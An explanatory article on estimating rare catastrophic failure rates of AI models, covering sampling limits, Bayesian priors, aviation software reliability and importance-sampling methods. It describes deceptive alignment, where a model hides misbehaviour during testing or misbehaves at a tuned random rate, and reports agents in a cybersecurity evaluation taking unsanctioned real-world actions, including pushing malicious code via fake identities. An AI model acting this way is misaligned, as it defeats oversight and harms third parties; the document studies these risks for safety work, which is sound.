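# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI behaviour that is too rare to observe by sampling

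## What is being estimated and why rare failures matter

Low probability estimation means working out how often an AI model will do some specific bad thing when that thing is too rare to turn up in testing. Developers normally measure a failure rate by running the model on random inputs, having a person or another program check each output, and counting the failures. This plain sampling works when failures are fairly common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of the responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, enough for a decent estimate. They also cite the report on the much newer GPT-6 Astra, which gives a share of 0.0% and reports no attempt by the model to get around an automatic review.

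Seeing no failures in testing doesn't establish the true failure rate. Suppose a developer has a sampling budget (the number of runs it can make and check) of ten thousand. It will probably see no failures if the true rate is one in a hundred thousand, and almost certainly none if the rate is one in a trillion. Once millions of people used them, a model with the first rate would fail far more often than a model with the second.

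### The model, the inputs and the detector

Stating the problem exactly takes three ingredients. The model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The input distribution D assigns a probability to every possible input. The catastrophe detector C is a procedure, often another AI model, that examines an output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The quantity wanted is

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for a random x from D.

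This is the probability that the detector C fires when the model M runs on a random input x drawn from D. The target event is the outcome C(M(x)) = 1. The probability depends on M, D and C together, so the same model can have different failure rates under a different input distribution or detector.

An example from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), a powerful engineering assistant, illustrates the notation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on how to keep AI systems to the aims their developers intend. In its example, the input x is a project description and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. The company that runs the assistant wants help with all sorts of projects, but wants it never to suggest building a doomsday device. C checks each suggestion for large-scale harm. ARC reserves the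 word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

ARC assumes that the company has the resources to run C during training but not on every output afterwards. If it could check every output, it could block whatever C flagged and would not need to estimate a probability. ARC adds that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe action to fall back on. It also assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and admits that nobody yet knows how to build one.

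C can be quite elaborate and still count as a formal definition. A companion post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, shows how to define the event "M writes buggy code" by giving M's output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and setting C to 1 if the answer ends in "YES". Once the definition is fixed, the probability is a definite number and an estimate of it can be right or wrong, even if people dispute whether the definition captures buggy code. This is a large part of why the problem appeals to ARC, whose earlier work often ran into concepts that are hard to define exactly.

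Understanding most of the methods requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text. The model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes in these layers are its activations. From the last activations it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The developer can have the model always choose the token with the highest logit, which makes it deterministic, or pick a token at random according to the probabilities, which is how chatbots usually run.

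In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) chose about the simplest target event that this framework allows. They picked a token at random, such as "tree", and asked how often a small deterministic model would give it the highest logit on inputs drawn from a simple distribution. The probabilities ranged from one in a hundred thousand down to one in a billion. Producing "tree" is harmless, and the Alignment Research Center concedes that a filter could block a single token anyway. But the toy event lets researchers test estimation methods that use less computation, because they can run the model billions of times as a one-off and compare the estimates with the true probability, which they can't do for a real catastrophe.

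### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can come about in two ways. In a deterministic model, only the choice of input is random, so a few unusual inputs with a combined probability of one in a million under D always produce the failure, and all other inputs never do. A model that picks its tokens at random can have the same failure rate without any unusual inputs, if each ordinary request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer.

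*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls the probability of a harmful output to one fixed query the "query risk". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation probability" for the same quantity, but for any target behaviour. The overall probability is the average of the query risk over the input distribution, so the definition above covers both kinds of rarity. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says the difference between the two kinds hardly matters mathematically, because one can treat the model's random choices as extra random bits attached to the input.

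Asking a model the same question thousands of times will eventually expose a failure that comes from random output, but never one that depends on an input the tester did not think of. Sampling one answer to each of many varied prompts, on the other hand, is a poor way to find failures that occur only once in ten thousand tries on any given prompt.

Angell and colleagues measured how much is missed by testing only one answer per request. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse, and added no tricks to get around refusals. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Another AI model judged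 the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat a single refusal as evidence that a model will always refuse.

Ordinary prompts can also lead to rare failures. Reichherzer and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-8B to complete one line of Python that compares two secret tokens. The secure answer calls a library function whose running time does not depend on the secret. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, both before and after they trained the model further on secure examples. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to measure both failure rates well enough to confirm that the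 training had helped.

### Why a failure that never appears in testing matters

The simplest reason rare failures matter is that models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed language models process billions a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. It would produce an average of one harmful output a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, and the chance of a week without one is below one in a thousand. Yet the same model would have a 99.9% chance of completing a thousand-query test without a failure.

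The arithmetic also shows why it is worth telling one tiny probability from another:

| True failure rate | At a million queries a day | At a billion queries a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one in a hundred thousand | 10 failures a day | 10,000 failures a day |
| one in a million | 1 failure a day | 1,000 failures a day |
| one in a billion | 1 failure in about 3 years | 1 failure a day |
| one in a trillion | 1 failure in about 2,700 years | 1 failure in about 3 years |

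Whether the failure rate in a row is tolerable depends on the kind of failure. One leaky line of code a day may be only a nuisance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives the example of medical infrastructure, where even a single failure can be unacceptable.

These averages hold only if the queries in use follow the same distribution as the queries behind the estimate, and often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use. It can occur because the world changes after testing, or because users cause it deliberately. The Alignment Research Center notes that users often "jailbreak" AI systems shortly after release, meaning that they find prompts that defeat the safety training. The model can also have learned a goal that matches its developer's wishes on the training inputs but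 not on others, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In each case, an event that was extremely rare in testing can become common, which Hilton gives as the main reason to care about such tiny probabilities.

Even a small change in wording can greatly raise the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword the StrongREJECT questions without changing their meaning or trying to trick anyone. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's query risk on it at about one in eight million. The most harmful of 25 rewordings asked for the "leading method" to encourage xenophobic "stances", and its estimated risk was 28%. The lower figure is far too small for anyone to have checked it by counting failures, so there is little reason to trust the exact ratio between the two. At a rate of 28%, though, a handful of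 attempts would be enough to see the failure.

A third reason is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested, in order to act on other aims later. This is a special case of distribution shift, unusual in that the model itself picks the inputs on which to misbehave. In Hilton's toy example, a model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles, without its developers knowing. It does exactly what they want until it finds that 2032 has arrived, and then does something completely different. To trigger this, testers would have to make the inputs look convincingly like they came from 2032, and just changing the dates on old articles would probably leave inconsistencies that a capable model could detect.

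A deceptive model might not need to detect that testing is over. The Alignment Research Center observes that an AI system typically spends more time in deployment than in training. A model could therefore misbehave at random with a constant probability, low enough that it probably won't misbehave during training but high enough that it probably will at some point in deployment.

ARC argues that estimating a probability would help because a deceptive model will occasionally misjudge its situation and act catastrophically during a test. If it slips once in ten billion inputs, say, no practical amount of testing will catch it. A harmless model should produce a plan for a doomsday device far less often, because such a plan is too complicated to produce by accident. The two probabilities would differ so much that even a very rough estimate could tell the models apart. I find no error in the arithmetic,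 but the argument requires that the slips have some probability under D and that C can recognise at least some of them, and ARC describes cases in which one or the other condition fails.

### Where the problem came from, and four ways to attack it

ARC set out the problem in a 2024 essay, mainly as a criticism of adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs on which a model fails and training on them. If such inputs are rare enough, the search will find none, so finding none doesn't show that none exist. Wu and Hilton then designed an experiment to study the problem quantitatively, in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Webb and colleagues had studied a version of it for image-recognition models some years earlier.

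The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now lists low probability estimation among the research problems of its Alignment Project, which also funded the work of Angell and colleagues. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* gives as a reason that a system intending to subvert human supervision may act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, a concern close to deceptive alignment. It also lists as an open question whether new methods can do better on Wu and Hilton's tests.

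It is possible to estimate the probability of an event without observing it, as a simple example from ARC shows. Suppose the detector fires only when 20 separate features are all present in the model's output, and each is present in one run out of a hundred. Ordinary testing can measure how often each feature occurs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 occur together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but if a single cause makes them all occur together, the probability is 1/100. Every method for rare events relies on some assumption of this sort to extrapolate from what is common enough to measure. The proposed methods fall into four families according to what they measure.

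Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then weights each failure it finds by how probable that input was under the original distribution. A related method samples answers to a fixed query from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then corrects for how much more likely the harmful answers have become. Extrapolation measures failures under conditions where they are common and extends the trend to conditions where they are rare. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) does this by blending a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary runs and estimates the probability of the target event from the distribution's tail, without finding any failures.

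## What plain sampling can and cannot show

If plain sampling finds k failures in n runs, its estimate of the true failure rate p is k/n. This is right on average for any p, but when failures are rare, the estimate from a single test can be badly off.

Suppose the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for the next. Each run passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which depends only on np, the average number of failures in n runs. When np is far below 1, the test will most likely find no failures and the estimate of p will be zero.

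### Ten thousand runs without a failure

Suppose again that the developer has a budget of ten thousand runs, and that every run passes. This outcome has probability 0.37 if p is one in ten thousand, 0.90 if p is one in a hundred thousand, and 0.99999999 if p is one in a trillion. The last two rates differ by a factor of ten million, but the clean result is only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower rate, so it gives the developer almost no reason to believe one over the other.

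A test with no failures is evidence against high failure rates. A model that fails once in a thousand runs on average has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing ten thousand runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". Ten thousand runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000.

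A model with a failure rate at that bound would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. A model that never fails would get the same bound from the same test. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without a prior view of which rates are likely.

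The rule of three also shows how large a test must be. Suppose the developer wants to establish by sampling alone, with 95% confidence, that a deployment of N uses will produce fewer than one failure on average. The bound 3/n must then be below 1/N, so the test must be more than three times as large as the deployment (n > 3N).

### How many runs a precise estimate needs

A developer who wants to measure p, and not just bound it, needs to see failures. The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Ten failures therefore give a relative error of about 32%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, which means about 100/p runs.

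| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 10,000 runs | Clean runs for a 95% bound at this rate | Runs to measure it within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one in a thousand | 0.00005 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| one in ten thousand | 0.37 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| one in a hundred thousand | 0.90 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| one in a million | 0.99 | 3 million | 100 million |
| one in a billion | 0.99999 | 3 billion | 100 billion |
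| one in a trillion | 0.99999999 | 3 trillion | 100 trillion |

Even a very large sample can give only a rough estimate of the smallest probabilities. Wu and Hilton obtained their ground truth from 2³² runs, about 4.3 billion, for each combination of model and input distribution. A token with a probability of one in a hundred thousand would occur about 43,000 times in that many runs, giving a relative error of half a percent. A token with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times, giving a relative error of nearly 50%, which is still small enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in ten million.

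### The limit depends on the budget

The figure of one in ten thousand is just the reciprocal of a sampling budget, which depends on the resources needed to run the model and check its output. Wu and Hilton allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls so that plain sampling would almost never find the target event. At the top of their probability range, however, it would find at least one instance about half the time. They could use 65,536 times as many runs to establish the ground truth because their models had at most four layers and checking an output meant looking at a single token.

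Plain sampling gives weaker bounds for long agent runs, because a developer can collect far fewer of them than short answers. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, often with access to tools and the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models on cybersecurity challenges, with 122 runs in total. If none of those runs had shown the behaviour being measured, the 95% upper bound on its probability would have been about 2.4%, or one run in forty. That is about 80 times higher than the bound from ten thousand clean runs.

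The hundreds of steps within each run share a task and a history, so they are far from independent. An agent may follow its instructions at every step of one run and break them repeatedly in another. Counting each step as a separate test would therefore make the sample look much larger than it is.

### What prior beliefs contribute

Bayesian statistics can assign probabilities to the possible values of p. It starts from a prior, which is the distribution of probability over those values before the test, and reweights each value by the probability of the test result if that value were true. After zero failures, the weights are the probabilities (1 − p)ⁿ from above. When n is ten thousand, all rates below one in a hundred thousand get weights between 0.90 and 1, so the test barely changes their relative probabilities.

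Two people with different priors can therefore see the same clean test and still have very different estimates of p. Suppose one considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The other considers every tenfold range from one in a trillion up to 1 equally likely, so a rate between one in a billion and one in a hundred million is as plausible as one between 10% and 100%.

| | All rates equally likely | All powers of ten equally likely |
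| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that p is below one in a million, before the test | 0.0001% | 50% |
| The same, after 10,000 clean runs | 1% | 77% |
| Probability that p is below one in a billion, after 10,000 clean runs | 0.001% | 39% |
| Expected failures in a billion uses, after 10,000 clean runs | 100,000 | 5,600 |

Both would now agree that a rate above one in a thousand is very unlikely. But for a model with millions of users, what matters is whether the rate is below one in a million. One of them gives that a probability of 1% and the other 77%, and almost all of the difference comes from their priors.

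Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked through the same problem for programs that run continuously. An observer who initially considers all failure rates equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should expect a 50:50 chance of another t hours without one. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more. By the same reasoning, a developer who starts with the first prior described above should, after ten thousand clean runs, give about even odds that the next ten thousand will also be clean.

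They then asked what someone would have to believe before testing a program to conclude, after only a thousand hours without failure, that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer gives the program a 45.8% chance before the test, and the thousand hours raise this to 50%. In another, the starting figure is 49.9%.

A developer might justify a strong prior by pointing to earlier models that turned out safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered the equivalent argument for software development methods. If someone starts out ignorant of a method's success rate and sees it succeed n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the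 old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. I see no reason to expect similarity to be easier to measure for AI models, whose developers change the training data and methods between generations.

### The same limit in aircraft and reactor software

The problem was pressing for Littlewood and Strigini because civil aviation regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime.

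Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for rates like this. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing a single copy would take over a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

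AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they can run many copies of a model in parallel and a short query takes seconds. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month in use and a tester can run ten a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The 3N rule likewise implies that sampling works when a test can be larger than the deployment. It might therefore work for a model that advises on a few thousand major decisions a year, if the test inputs resemble the real ones closely enough, but it does not work for a chatbot that answers billions of queries a day.

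Finding and fixing bugs may also take far too long to bring a program to the required reliability, even if a fitted trend replaces the last part of testing. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure rate had fallen as its programmers removed bugs. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

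A fix can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the fix are weaker evidence about the fixed program. The same applies to retraining an AI model. A developer who trains away a failure has a different model and, strictly speaking, has to start counting clean runs again.

Engineers also hoped to get around the limits of testing through redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion, a rate too low to measure by testing the whole system. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others and tend to make several versions fail at once. Butler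 and Finelli add that an observer could test a voting system for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still be wrong about its failure rate by a factor of several hundred. The same caution applies when a developer multiplies a model's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures.

Regulators responded in different ways. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, no one could assume a failure probability below one in ten thousand per demand for safety-critical software, so the rest of the plant's design had to provide any further safety required. Aviation authorities set no numerical requirement for software errors and instead issued guidance on good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini thought gave far less assurance than was needed.

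### Conservative priors and dependent runs

Later work tried to make the Bayesian approach usable without a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method computes the most pessimistic answer from any prior consistent with those beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that p is at most one in a million, and wants to know whether it is at most one in a hundred thousand. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at one in a million and the other 10% just above one in a hundred thousand. Ten thousand clean runs then raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.8%. Reaching 95% takes about 83,000 clean runs, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't make rates of one in a billion practical to test, and the assessor still has to justify the 90%.

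All the calculations so far also assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended the conservative approach to assessors who doubt this. Their model has a second parameter, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean runs becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

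If λ equals p, a failure does not make the next run more likely to fail, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p, so a test of any length counts as a single run. For values of λ between these, when p is small, n runs count as roughly (1 − λ)n independent ones. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so bursts are a tenth as frequent as single failures would be, and a test is more likely to miss them all. Ten thousand clean runs then count as about a thousand, and the 95% bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

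A tester can often keep a language model's runs independent by drawing a fresh input for each run and clearing the model's memory between runs. The runs may not be independent if the tester reuses prompts. Sampling 100 answers to each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 runs, but if the failure depends on the prompt, the tester has examined only 100 cases and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Generating prompts from a few templates causes a milder version of the same problem.

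When an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent, a test with no failures can justify less confidence than a test with some, as Salako and Zhao (2022) found in a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The likely reason is that a system with rare, long bursts of failure would also usually produce a clean record, while a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because a long enough clean record lowers that confidence.

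### A failure rate that sampling can measure

When a failure is common, a small test is enough to estimate its rate roughly. UK AISI tested how well agents solve cybersecurity challenges on a simulated network, but between 25 and 28 July 2026 some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. UK AISI later found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%. A standard 95% interval that treats the runs as independent goes from about 4% to 15%.

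The rate differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. Nine of the ten affected runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, giving a rate of 21% with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs and an interval from below 0.1% to about 15%.

These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The true intervals are therefore wider. But dependence weakens this result less than it would weaken a result with no failures. Even if only one of the nine Mythos 5 failures counted as independent evidence, a model with a failure rate below one in a thousand would have had less than a 5% chance of producing any failures in 43 runs.

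The rate applies to the conditions of the test, which were unusual. UK AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs. Even if all five had the same failure rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 7%, which is too high to show that any of them was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

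## Searching for inputs that cause the failure and reweighting them

Importance sampling estimates the probability of an event too rare for plain sampling by running the model on inputs where the event is common, then correcting for how rare those inputs are in actual use. A tester might take most prompts from topics on which the model tends to fail, and count each failure as a small fraction of one because real users seldom raise those topics. Engineers have long used the technique to estimate how often structures and aircraft fail. It works well if the tester knows which inputs cause failures, but missing some of them can make the estimate badly wrong without any visible sign.

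### Why reweighting gives the right answer on average

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution D, and let F be the set of inputs on which the model produces the target event. For a deterministic model, the true failure rate P is the sum of p(x) over all x in F. Now take any other distribution q(x), called the proposal distribution, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

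P = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)], with both sums over x in F.

The right-hand side is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of a quantity that equals the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester can therefore estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, running the model on them, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by n. If q makes a failing input a thousand times more likely than it is under D, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under D.

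Being right on average says little about a single test. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)²/q(x) − P²], again summing over x in F.

When q equals p, the method is plain sampling and the formula reduces to P(1 − P)/n. Each failing input contributes p(x) times its weight to the sum, so most of the error comes from failing inputs with large weights, which are the ones to which q gives too little probability.

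The estimate would have zero variance if the proposal gave each failing input x the probability p(x)/P and every other input none. Every run would then fail and have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing P and all the failing inputs, but a search can try to approximate it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that methods that learn such an approximation first have to find many failures.

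### An example with twelve features

Suppose an input has 12 features, each independently on with probability 0.1. The model fails when features 1 to 6 are all on, which I will call failure A. Its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so plain sampling of ten thousand inputs would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

A tester who suspects these six features can draw inputs in which each is on with probability 0.5 and leave the other six unchanged. Failure A now has probability 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, and ten thousand runs produce about 156 failures. Each failure has weight (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064. Adding up the 156 weights and dividing by ten thousand gives one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 160 million runs for the same precision.

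Other choices of probability for the six features show how the error shrinks as the proposal gets closer to the ideal:

| Probability that each of features 1 to 6 is on | Expected failures in 10,000 runs | Weight of each failure | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.0014 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 0.000064 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 5,314 | 0.0000019 | 0.9% |
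| 1 (ideal) | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0% |

### When the search misses a route to failure

Suppose the model also fails when features 7 to 11 are all on (failure B), which has probability 0.1⁵, or one in a hundred thousand. The total failure rate is then about 11 in a million, and B accounts for ten of those eleven. A tester who doesn't know about B uses the same proposal, with features 1 to 6 at 0.5.

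The proposal leaves features 7 to 11 at 0.1, so ten thousand runs contain 0.1 cases of B on average, and about 90% of such tests contain none. A test with no cases of B still contains about 156 cases of A and gives an estimate of one in a million with an apparent error of 8%. The true rate is eleven times higher, but nothing in the results shows this.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased, because over very many tests, occasional huge overestimates among the other 10% balance the usual underestimates. When a case of B turns up, its weight depends on how many of features 1 to 6 are on in the same run. That one failure adds about 5 in a million to the estimate if three of them are on, but 3,400 in a million, about 300 times the true rate, if none are. The proposal worked well for A, but its true relative error for the total is about 1,270%, compared with 300% for plain sampling with the same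 number of runs.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this for a system with two failure regions when the proposal is aimed at only one. The measured error looks small, but the estimate settles on a value that can be far too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) treats this hidden underestimation as the main risk of using importance sampling on a system whose workings the tester can't inspect.

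A tester who knows about B can fix the estimate by raising features 1 to 6 in half of the runs and features 7 to 11 in the other half, then computing the weights from the combined distribution. Ten thousand runs then contain about 78 cases of A and 156 of B, and the estimated total is accurate to within about 7%. Testers also commonly mix in some inputs from the original distribution. This caps the weights, which prevents the huge overestimates, but it doesn't make B easier to find.

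The error from missing a route depends on that route's share of the total failure probability. If the tester had found B and missed A, the estimate would usually have been about ten in a million when the truth was eleven, which is close enough for practical purposes. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) studies this kind of case because finding every important region can take an infeasible amount of computation in problems with many dimensions. However, a search finds the failures that are easiest to reach, which may not be the most probable ones.

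Adaptive methods, which adjust the proposal as they find failures, can have the same problem. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with only two input variables and three failure regions, in which these methods easily overlook the third region as the failure becomes rarer. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that real systems often have several separate failure modes, and gives examples from structures, energy systems and aerospace. A language model has far more possible inputs than any of these examples, and nobody has a list of its failure modes.

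The estimate still provides a lower bound on the true rate. It is never negative and its average equals the true rate, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is 20 or more times the true rate is at most 1 in 20. A tester who gets an estimate of one in a million can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 20 million. The estimate gives no comparable upper bound, so it is more useful for showing that a model is dangerous enough to need more work than for showing that it is safe.

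### Changing the probability of each token separately

In the twelve-feature example, the tester guessed which features to raise. Wu and Hilton used two algorithms that determine this from the model. Both search for inputs that raise the target token's logit, written M_t(x), because the target event happens when that logit is the highest.

The first is independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS). It applies to inputs of a fixed length k in which the original distribution picks each token independently, so that p(x) is the product of k separate probabilities p₁(x₁) to p_k(x_k). ITGIS keeps this structure and changes the probabilities at each position i:

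qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1. The score sᵢ(xᵢ) measures how much the token xᵢ at position i tends to raise the target logit. T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. Before rescaling, a score of 2 multiplies a token's probability by about 7 at T = 1 and by about 55 at T = 0.5.

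The scores come from gradients. An input can be represented as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the target logit with respect to this table estimates how the logit would change if any one token were replaced by any other. A single backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, gives these estimates for every replacement at once. Trying the replacements one by one in a model with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens would take tens of thousands of runs for each position.

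These gradients are only linear approximations and differ between inputs, so sᵢ is their average over inputs drawn from q. The scores and q therefore depend on each other and have to be computed iteratively. The method starts with q equal to p, then repeatedly draws inputs from q, computes their gradients, updates a running average, and rebuilds q from the new scores. The weight of each failure is easy to compute exactly, as the product of pᵢ(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ) over all positions.

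A proposal q has to make failures common without moving so far from p that the weights become erratic. The Alignment Research Center notes that the exponential form, q ∝ p × exp(s/T), is the best compromise between these aims in a precise sense. For a given score function s, it maximises the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger T keeps q closer to p.

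ITGIS works badly when the target event depends on how tokens combine, because it requires tokens to be independent. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose each of these positions has a thousand equally likely tokens. No token raises the logit on average, since each one helps only if the other position holds the same token. If ITGIS does concentrate on one token for both positions, it will sample that pair very often and almost never sample the other 999 matching pairs, which is another case of the missed-route problem.

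### A random walk through possible inputs

The second algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS), drops that requirement. Its proposal distribution scores the whole input at once, using the target logit itself:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T).

Two matching tokens now get a high probability together without either becoming more likely on its own. The drawback is that no one can sample from this distribution directly, because rescaling it exactly would require adding up its values over every possible input. MHIS instead takes a random walk from one input to another, with rules that make it visit each input in proportion to q(x) in the long run. Each step goes as follows:

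1. Pick a random position in the current input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to the token at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient suggests will raise the logit. The result is a candidate input x′.
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, r), where r = [q(x′) × φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) × φ(x′ | x)]. Otherwise stay at x.

In the formula, φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ when the walk is at x. The ratio r corrects for the gradient making some suggestions more likely than their reverse. It contains q only as a ratio, so the unknown rescaling constant cancels. Wu and Hilton adapted the gradient step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that finds token strings that jailbreak a model. The attack only searches for a prompt that works, whereas the acceptance rule in MHIS tracks how probable each discovery was.

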